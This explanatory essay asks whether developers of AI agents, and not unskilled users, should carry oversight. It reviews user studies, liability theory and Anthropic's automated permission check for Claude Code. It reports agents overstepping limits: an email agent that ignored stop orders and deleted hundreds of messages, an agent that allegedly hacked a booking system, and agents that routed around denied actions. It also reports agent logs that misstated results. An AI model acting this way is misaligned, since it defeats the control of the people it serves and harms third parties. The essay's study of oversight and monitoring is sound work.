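# Whether developers of AI agents should carry the oversight that unskilled users cannot

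## What overseeing an AI agent involves and who could do it

An AI agent is software in which a language model takes a goal stated in ordinary words, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. When a chatbot drafts an email, the person who asked for it still decides whether to send it. *Acting with AI* (2026), an article on accident law, describes the chain from request to result in that case as short and transparent. An agent with access to the email account can send the email itself, and some agents do such work on a schedule while their owner is asleep.

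In most current products, the person who typed the request has to notice when the AI agent goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this responsibility falls almost entirely on users, who get plenty of advice to review and double-check the agent's work but hardly any means of doing so. Whether it should stay with them depends on what the oversight involves, and a small household chore illustrates most of it.

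### From a goal to a deleted email

Suppose someone tells an agent to tidy their inbox. The request leaves most of the decisions open. Clutter could mean newsletters or anything older than a year, and tidying could mean archiving or deleting. The model makes these choices when it draws up a plan, such as sorting messages by sender, picking out the ones that never got an answer and deleting them. Another layer of the software then turns the plan into commands to the mail account, possibly hundreds of them before the user has read the first progress report. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, calls the distance between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". It argues that the user hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent also decides how to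 do the job.

Before the agent runs, a person can limit it to one folder or refuse it permission to delete, which Passi and Singh call steering. While the agent works, the user can watch and halt it, or answer approval prompts, which are requests to allow a single action before the agent takes it. Afterwards, the user can read a record of what the agent did and, if the mail service keeps deleted messages for a while, undo some of the damage.

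In February 2026 this chore went wrong for Summer Yue, who should have been good at it as director of alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it by instant message to stop. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

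Several parties were involved that afternoon, or could have been. The developer is the company or project that builds the agent and sets its safeguards and defaults (the settings that apply unless somebody changes them). The user is the person who gives the agent its task, including a programmer who writes software with an agent's help. A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to work for its staff or customers. Someone using an agent to tidy a private inbox usually has no deployer.

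Oversight means supervising an agent so that someone notices its failures and stops or repairs them. Baseline competence is the supervisory ability that an ordinary user has without special training and will probably keep. Keeping it matters because many people will read every prompt carefully in their first week, but a safeguard that works only for that week is of little use.

### Four conditions, and what an unskilled user lacks

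Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

The inbox user has some of the knowledge that oversight requires. Nobody else knows that the message from an unfamiliar address came from the new landlord. But an unskilled user doesn't know how agents fail. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, explains that the "check with me" instruction had worked in Yue's pilot, but her full inbox was too large for it. Weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox give a user no hint that the instruction may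 stop working on a big one, and may even suggest that it will keep working.

Observation is hard even when the developer records everything. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce two city names. Checking only the result is unreliable because a faulty method can produce an acceptable result. In the biology laboratory, an agent asked to average the movement of a group of flies used the movement of just one, and by luck the figure fell within the permitted error. Similarly, a tidy inbox doesn't show that an agent sorted it correctly, since the user cannot see what the agent removed.

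Some ways of controlling an agent are more reliable than others. A user can write "confirm before acting" in the prompt, but the model may stop following that instruction. Removing the agent's permission to delete in the mail account's settings prevents it from deleting emails whatever the model does. A beginner has little reason to know the difference, because both feel like telling the agent what it may do.

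Yue noticed and understood the failure as it happened but could not intervene in time from her phone. More skill at that moment would not have helped her. Training can supply knowledge and make a record easier to read, but it cannot add a stop command that works from a phone. At least one of the four conditions therefore depends on the product rather than the user. Passi and Singh observe that developers tend to offer intervention and some control while neglecting knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

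### Why practice may not help

One might hope that users simply get better at this. The research on automation gives several reasons for doubt.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. For example, the inbox user might glance at a list of 80 messages marked for deletion and assume the list is correct. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving prompts without reading them after seeing many. Mitchell and colleagues attribute it to the way agents now work, with the user having to answer a stream of requests before the agent can proceed. Their evidence includes Anthropic's own account of its programming agent, Claude Code.

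*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the older and deeper problem, using power stations, process plants and flight decks. Designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to do whatever they could not automate, including watching for the automatic system's failures. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, so Bainbridge judged it "humanly impossible" to monitor for rare faults unaided. Skills also fade without use, and the better the automation, the less practice the operator gets and the more each remaining intervention demands. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, but users of consumer agents get no training, even though the agents run smoothly for weeks.

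The analogy is limited because a reactor operator may have only seconds to act, whereas a mail service can keep deleted messages for a month at little cost. Bainbridge's own advice to designers was to make shutdown automatic where it is simple and cheap, rather than rely on a person.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent needs authority to act. This distinction is fair, but much of their evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other kinds of automation, chatbots and self-reports. It therefore supports the concern better than it supports any estimate of how much skill people would lose.

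When oversight fails, the person nearest the machine tends to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who protects a system by absorbing responsibility for it, despite having barely any control over it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made serious mistakes, but their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and they had to infer it from a misleading reading of another tank. Newspapers blamed human error. Yue similarly called her deleted inbox a "rookie mistake".

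### Who might carry the burden

The case for leaving oversight with users is that they chose to delegate, they get the benefit, and only they know what they wanted. If others bear the consequences, the argument goes, users will delegate more than they should, and developers who must answer for every careless use will release fewer useful tools. OpenAI took roughly this position when it introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025 and assured users, in a passage that Passi and Singh quote, "you're always in control". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar legal argument about finance. It says a brokerage that uses a general AI model can prevent breaches of securities law more easily than the model's developer can, because the brokerage has a compliance team. This is a good argument about brokerages, but it applies poorly to a person using an agent on a phone, who has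 no such team.

Others would put the burden on the developer. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, reasons that the developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, can spread the cost of safety through the price, and can find defects that an opaque system hides from everyone else. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the person visibly at the end of the chain, such as a physician or a driver, often seems able to have prevented the harm but had no real control over its source. Segal would concentrate liability on whoever can observe and govern the risk across a whole population. In the inbox case, only the developer has a chance of seeing the pattern, because each user sees a single disaster. Herbosch would still hold a doctor accountable for relying on a tool despite knowing its error rate, and thinks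 that in general a user's accountability should grow with their capacity to make an informed decision. By that standard, an unskilled user would bear rather little responsibility.

Passi and Singh want developers and deployers to share the work of oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues hold much the same view (Samir Passi co-wrote both papers). The strength of this position is that it gives each duty to the party able to carry it out. Only the developer can make an agent's actions easy to follow and its limits hard to breach, while staff depend on their employer for the time, training and authority to stop the agent mid-task. Users still contribute their judgement, under conditions that make judgement possible. The position is harder to apply to private users, who have no deployer. Either the user or the developer takes on what an employer would have done, or it goes undone.

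Finally, one could withhold agents from people who cannot supervise them. Society does this with cars and prescription drugs, and the argument is strongest where an agent can do irreversible harm, especially to third parties who never agreed to the risk. Bainbridge comes closest to making this argument, though about industrial plants rather than consumer software: if a failure happens too fast for a person to respond, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences would be unacceptable, "the process should not be built." A developer could apply this to agents without banning beginners from the whole product, for example by withholding only the power to delete permanently. The drawback of withholding agents is that people who would have benefited from them go without, possibly including those who most need help with their paperwork.

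### The cheapest cost avoider

Much of the legal argument over these positions uses a test from Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of accident law. A short Federalist Society explainer gives the example of a factory whose smoke bothers a household. The factory should bear the cost if filters cost less than moving the family, and the household should if moving costs less. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* summarises the main aim as minimising the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them, with the costs of spreading losses and running the legal system also counted. If a party spends x on precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that spending and h is the harm, the aim is to minimise x + p(x)h. The burden goes to whoever can achieve the lowest total, whether or not they did anything wrong.

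This example applies the test to inbox agents, using invented figures. A million people use the agent for a year. Without precautions, 5 per cent of them lose an average of $200 to a bad deletion, so the expected harm is $10 per user, or $10 million in total. Reading every approval prompt takes each user 20 minutes a year, worth $5 at $15 an hour. Unskilled users who read the prompts catch 30 per cent of the bad deletions, and skilled users catch 80 per cent. The developer could instead hold all deletions for 30 days and block bulk deletions automatically, which would prevent 80 per cent of the harm and cost $2 million a year plus $1 per user in lost convenience.

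| Arrangement (invented figures) | Precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Unskilled users read every prompt | $5m | $7m | $12m |
| Skilled users read every prompt | $5m | $2m | $7m |
| Developer adds safeguards | $3m | $2m | $5m |
| Developer adds safeguards and asks the user one question before any bulk deletion | $3.5m | $1m | $4.5m |

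The last row assumes that the question takes each user two minutes a year and halves the harm that remains.

On these numbers, making unskilled users check is worse than doing nothing. Reading the prompts is worthwhile only if users catch more than half the bad deletions, so the result depends heavily on their catch rate, which experiments can estimate. Training each user for an hour wouldn't solve this, since it would add $15 million. The cheapest option still requires users to answer a single question, about what they know best.

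The developer's advantage comes mostly from having many users. Safeguards that cost $2 million come to $2 per user with a million users and $200 per user with 10,000. With the other assumptions unchanged, the safeguards are better than doing nothing only above about 286,000 users. This is a problem for small volunteer projects, and it suggests that the same test could have different results for a large company and for a hobbyist who publishes an agent online. A larger loss per accident would lower the threshold.

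People disagree about how much it would cost each party to avoid harm, though comparing those costs is easy once they are known. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find developers the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. It also reports that the operator's ability to reduce harm shrinks as the system becomes more autonomous or as the developer knows more than the operator does. Segal objects that courts will misidentify the least-cost avoider because the user was present and the designer was not. Segal therefore builds on a variant from *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972), which looks for the best decision maker, the party best able to weigh the costs of an accident against the costs of avoiding it.

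### Checking, paying and taking the blame

Calabresi's test determines who pays, in the hope that whoever pays will also take care. People arguing about AI agents often treat who should pay, who should take care and who deserves the blame as the same question, but the answers can be different parties.

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) uses a numerical example to show how a manufacturer's choice of what to build can depend on who pays for harm. A system such as a self-driving car comes in a cheap version, which needs the human to step in 60 per cent of the time, and a better one, which needs it 20 per cent of the time. Counting development, human effort and accidents, the better version costs society slightly less (39 units against 41). If users bear all the harm, the manufacturer earns 11 on the cheap version and 7 on the better one,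 so it builds the cheap one. If the manufacturer bears the harm, the profits become −1 and 1, so it builds the better one.

However, a quarter of the users in the example do not realise how inattentive they are, so they undervalue the product, and the manufacturer can raise its profit from 1 to 2 by charging a price that only the other three quarters will pay. Liability then makes the system safer but prices out the naive users, which has the same effect as withholding it from them. It is doubtful how far this applies to agents, because the model assumes that the machine causes less harm than the unaided human, whereas an agent can cause harm that would not otherwise occur, such as deleting a user's inbox.

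Compensation can also be owed without fault, or split between parties. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes that enterprises fund compensation for some physical harms from AI, modeled on workers' compensation, where an injured employee receives a set benefit without having to prove negligence. *Sharing Residual Liability* examines rules that divide the loss between the injurer and the victim. Under either scheme, a developer could pay for all or part of the loss from a deleted inbox while the user still did some of the checking.

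Yue blamed herself, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, attributes the same event to a malfunction of the agent. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California whose remarks Ahmed reports, warns of "accountability laundering", in which a company denies responsibility and blames the algorithm.

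A case from Australia shows how all three differ. A man asked his agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). He had no reason to expect this, so he could hardly have checked for it, and the person who lost the place had no chance to check anything. Someone could still owe that person compensation. If compensation required a finding of blame, the developer could use a defence that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) anticipates, in which those who design and operate an agent point to its relative autonomy to absolve themselves.

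## Experiments with people who supervise agents

The catch rates in the inbox example were invented, but since 2025 several groups of researchers have measured real ones by giving people an agent's work with known faults in it. Their results partly support the common explanation that oversight fails because most users never become good at it. Skill helps, and people can improve, but skilled people also miss many faults, often for reasons that more skill would not fix.

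### Faults that look like success

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people aged 19 to 35 to write small Python programs with a coding agent. Six called themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each person did six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a "silent defect", meaning it was wrong but still passed the tests. Participants had to pass the tests before handing in their work, although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

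One task was to add up a member's charges. The faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error at once, because the balance should have been zero.

People readily spotted the errors that made the tests fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent, although they checked something beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those 65 cases the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. The average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the share fixed ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the refunds task.

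Participants mostly didn't know that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. This matters for any arrangement that relies on users to recognise when they need help. An observer couldn't have spotted the problem from how busy participants looked, either. People who fixed a defect spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it.

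*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with everyday errands. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web, shows its plan and asks for approval before irreversible actions. One errand was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct figure.

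Adding a pizza to an online basket went much better, with one failure in nine attempts. In the failed attempt, the agent's log listed three added items but the basket held only two, and the participant believed the log. During the aquarium errand, another participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

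### How much skill helps

In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Lack of skill is therefore part of the problem. But the advanced group failed to fix more than two in five, even though each program was a single function and the tasks required only ordinary Python.

If skilled users in the inbox example caught 57 per cent of bad deletions instead of 80, the total cost of having them read every prompt would rise from $7 million to about $9.3 million, only slightly less than the $10 million cost of doing nothing. Even users who caught every bad deletion could only match the $5 million total cost of the developer's safeguards, because the reading alone costs $5 million. This is only a rough guide, because the evidence comes from seven advanced programmers and concerns defects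 in code rather than wrongly deleted emails, but the assumption of 80 per cent now looks generous.

Interviews suggest that experienced programmers use much of their skill for a different purpose. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 16 used agents several times a week. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so the habits they described may be partly specific to that company.

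These programmers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some prepared carefully instead. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into small pieces whose results were easy to test. Small pieces also finish quickly, which probably explains why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. Someone using an agent to manage an inbox could do something similar by starting with one folder, but would first have to guess what might go wrong. Even in this expert group, one programmer had barely touched the settings and used the default mode.

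After the agent had finished, the programmers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work.

One of them had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed.

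Dhanorkar and her co-authors consider these shortcuts necessary because there is more material than anyone can read, and the shortcuts are sensible for a throwaway prototype. But programmers who rely on the tests will miss silent defects. Some of the programmers were stricter. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on what that programmer knew about the code. This takes a lot of work, since an agent that corrects one fault may change other parts of the program, and the reviewer then has to read it all again.

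### Where people look

A person who knows everything a task requires can still look in the wrong place. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. A familiar example is a pre-ticked box that consents to the sharing of personal data. The 22 participants, recruited through social media and word of mouth, did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on eight others. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different dark pattern. To supervise the agent, participants watched a recorded video of its work, which they could pause, allow to continue, or skip if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

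The paper reports that participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but its results table shows an improvement in only ten. Supervisors did worse in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided the manipulation, whether alone or supervising. The largest gain was on harmful default settings, which 33 per cent of people avoided alone and 80 per cent avoided as supervisors. On forced registration, where a site requires visitors to create an account before continuing, avoidance fell from 40 to 25 per cent. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could shift a result by roughly nine percentage points.

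There are two further reasons to be cautious about the gains. The comparison is with people browsing alone, so the gains include both what Operator avoided by itself and what its supervisors caught. Participants also often avoided the trap by abandoning the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This is safe in an experiment, but a real user who does it doesn't get what they wanted.

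Supervision also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent had selected. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of supervised cases, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. After the agent had picked a product, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the display changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. They already knew how to compare products online, so a lesson in online shopping would not have helped them.

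An agent's success also seems to make people less attentive. In the programming experiment, when a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Only six people were in the latter group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. But it fits Bainbridge's point about monitoring for rare faults, and it is worrying because a better agent produces longer runs of success. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

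Some of this inattention is reasonable. Several people in both parts of the study said they checked less when little was at stake, and one said the experimental tasks felt unimportant. People may take more care over their own money than over a Python exercise in an experiment. If so, the laboratory figures are too pessimistic for large purchases, though perhaps not for the small routine jobs that people most want to hand over to agents.

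### Whether a clearer display helps

If people look in the wrong place, a better display might show them where to look. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made two attempts at such a display. In the first, 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part before, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They saw three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what the task required, whether the agent had met each requirement and what it had assumed.

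Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. The steps in a flowchart can all look sensible even when the agent has carried one out badly, and several people accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. The specification also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. However, each kind of summary was tested on a different set of tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard those tasks were.

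The researchers then built a new interface around the specification and compared it with the ordinary one, using 12 new participants who each judged eight answers. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much. The averages they report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The entire improvement came from participants wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface.

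People who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. But the new interface also made people more confident in their mistakes. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. The researchers suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to this, because it appeared whenever the agent's record listed the requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. They also note that many participants repeated the search in a browser. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces, and few people would do it at home.

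*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly concludes that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. It also raises a problem that no display can solve. Participants encountered agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. An agent that is denied one action may also find another way to the same result, so a user who reads and understands a prompt and clicks "deny" may still not prevent what they objected to.

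### Practice, training and loss of skill

The best evidence that people can learn comes from the second half of the programming experiment. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had actually performed, then gave them three more tasks of the same kinds. The table shows how well participants handled the silent defects in each round.

| Step reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
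|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked no more often than before, but they recognised and fixed many more defects. The changes in the second and third rows could be due to chance. This is a large improvement from a small amount of feedback, and it counts against the idea that users cannot improve.

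I would not expect ordinary use to produce the same improvement.

Outside a laboratory, nobody tells users which of the results they accepted were wrong, so they can use an agent regularly without learning what they missed. Participants with more experience of agents fixed no more defects than the others, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit. Some of what participants learned from the feedback may also have been about the experiment. One concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", a lesson that is less useful outside a test. Participants also remained overconfident after feedback, with their average confidence on the silent defects falling only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

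Users might also learn to set rules in advance, as the experienced programmers did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether this protects people from an agent that goes beyond its task. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission policies blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided on every such action at a prompt. The policy writers also approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts, against 40 per cent in the other group. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected already. Only 16 of the 94 were policy writers, but the full sample gave a similar result. Telling untrained users to set their own limits may therefore leave them worse off.

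None of these experiments included a training course. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people which errors to expect and how to notice when their attention is flagging, but they did not test this. In the programming experiment, knowledge of Python was associated with better results but familiarity with agents was not, so a general course on agents might not teach what matters most. Someone who uses one agent for travel, tax and shopping would need to know something about all three.

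The claim by Mitchell and colleagues that overseeing agents weakens people's skills rests on studies that bear on agents to different degrees:

- An observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies concerns the ability to recognise abnormalities, which is close to what a supervisor does. But the doctors were specialists working with medical AI, and an observational study cannot easily exclude other causes of a decline.
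- A study of essay writing found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models. This is not a measure of whether they could spot an agent's mistakes.
- Research on older automation shows that passive operators lose track of what a system is doing. They may recover that awareness without having lost any lasting skill.
- The interviews with 17 programmers are about agents, but they record habits at one moment, not a decline over time. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent of each other.

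The claim is plausible, and the programming experiment supports part of the argument for it. If programming skill helps people find defects, and heavy use of agents erodes that skill, then heavy users will find fewer defects. The evidence for erosion is weak, because the study offers only remarks such as one graduate student's comment that their coding skills were "getting rusty". To settle the matter, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents and test them repeatedly without the agent's help.

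### Which failures training or design could cure

Training is most likely to help when people fail because they lack knowledge. The participant who ran a revealing test but misread the result needed to understand the program better, as did those who couldn't think of a relevant test. Feedback on real mistakes seems to help with this, but it is practical mainly for people who do one kind of work repeatedly, such as programmers or an employer's staff. It is much less practical for someone who gives an agent a different errand each week.

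Missing information is a problem for the interface to solve. The aquarium visitors could have said immediately whether they lived in Washington State, which affected the price, but only two of them noticed that the agent had assumed they did not. Participants liked being asked about such things, preferably all at once. Like the single question before a bulk deletion in the inbox example, these questions take little time to answer and concern something only the user knows.

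Lapses of attention are harder to prevent because experts have them too. Many participants in the programming experiment relied on the tests even though the instructions warned that the tests were incomplete. An interface can direct people's attention to the right place, but it can also reassure them when it shouldn't. People did respond to visible failures, so making more failures visible would help. That requires software that can detect them, and such software can often block the action without waiting for the user, in which case the developer is doing much of the oversight.

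Even with training and a clearer display, a person doesn't have time to read hundreds of actions, and an agent can still find a way around a refusal. Solving these problems requires limits on what the agent can do.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to ordinary consumers. Most of the evidence comes from sessions with programmers and employees of technology firms, and those sessions did not follow anyone over months of use. The 22 people who supervised Operator were the closest to the general public, but 21 of them had at least a bachelor's degree. Less experienced users would probably do worse on tasks that require technical knowledge. They might do better with their own inbox or bank account, where they know what they want and have something to lose, but these experiments did not put anyone's own money or messages at risk.

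## Claude Code: from user approval to an automated check

None of those experiments compared people with a machine doing the same checking. Anthropic has published such a comparison for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. It did so to justify a change in August 2026, when a second model took over most of the approving that users had done.

### Approving every command

Claude Code edits a software project's files and runs shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from starting a test to erasing a disk. Under its original settings, it asked for the user's approval before every file write and every shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls these settings "purposefully conservative". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' technical and safety features, recorded much the same arrangement.

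Approval prompts required users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users could not leave a long job unattended, because the agent would stop at the next prompt and wait.

Users found several ways around the approval prompts. The most drastic was an option called "dangerously skip permissions", which turns off nearly all of them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with that option on.

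Other users wrote rules that approved some commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and many of the rules allowed more than those users may have realised. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic reports that 43 per cent had rules of this sort and another 5 per cent allowed every shell command, but it does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules.

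A built-in sandbox, which keeps commands away from the rest of the computer, was a safer way to avoid prompts. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as hard to maintain, because users have to configure it for each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

People who kept the prompts approved 93 per cent of them according to the engineering article, and 97 per cent according to the August announcement.

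### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released its replacement, auto mode, as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except at organisations that handle medical data under a special configuration. Users can still switch back to approving commands themselves, in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode.

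Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, some on the programmer's own computer and some on a server that colleagues share. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, the agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, such a command goes through these steps:

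1. Claude Code compares it with the user's own rules. A rule that forbids the command blocks it, and a narrow rule that allows it usually lets it through. Very broad permissions, such as the one for all Python programs, have no effect in auto mode.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows the agent to read files and to edit most files in the project folder. Programmers normally keep a history of these files, so they can find and undo a bad edit.
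3. Almost everything else, including the deletion, goes to the automated check. A model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The second look prevents many needless refusals. When Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, while the full procedure blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, adding the second look raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

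The check receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the commands the agent has issued. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad command. It also withholds the web pages and files the agent has read, so that a prompt injection in them cannot influence the check directly. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. These omissions sometimes leave the check without relevant facts. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

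The check then allows or blocks the deletion based on what the user asked for. A user who says "Clean up old branches" hasn't mentioned the shared server, so the check should block the deletion. Anthropic's current documentation lists dozens of other actions that the check blocks by default, including mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to a live service and sending sensitive data to outsiders. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only with a specific instruction. For example, a user who says "You can force-push", which would let the agent overwrite a project's shared history, must also say which branch.

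After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. It is instructed not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. When the agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask, and the blocked action doesn't run.

In one case at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this, and the user had to say what to do next.

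Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The check treats this as a reason to block a push, which is an improvement on trusting the agent to remember. But when a conversation grows long, Claude Code condenses it, and the message that set the limit may disappear. Summer Yue discovered a similar weakness in her inbox. The documentation recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

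### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve most of them. An approval rate of 97 per cent therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To find out whether they were reading, someone had to show them a command they ought to refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

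The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
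| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands and missed 110. Adding a person to the check raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but it meant interrupting 1,053 people throughout their sessions.

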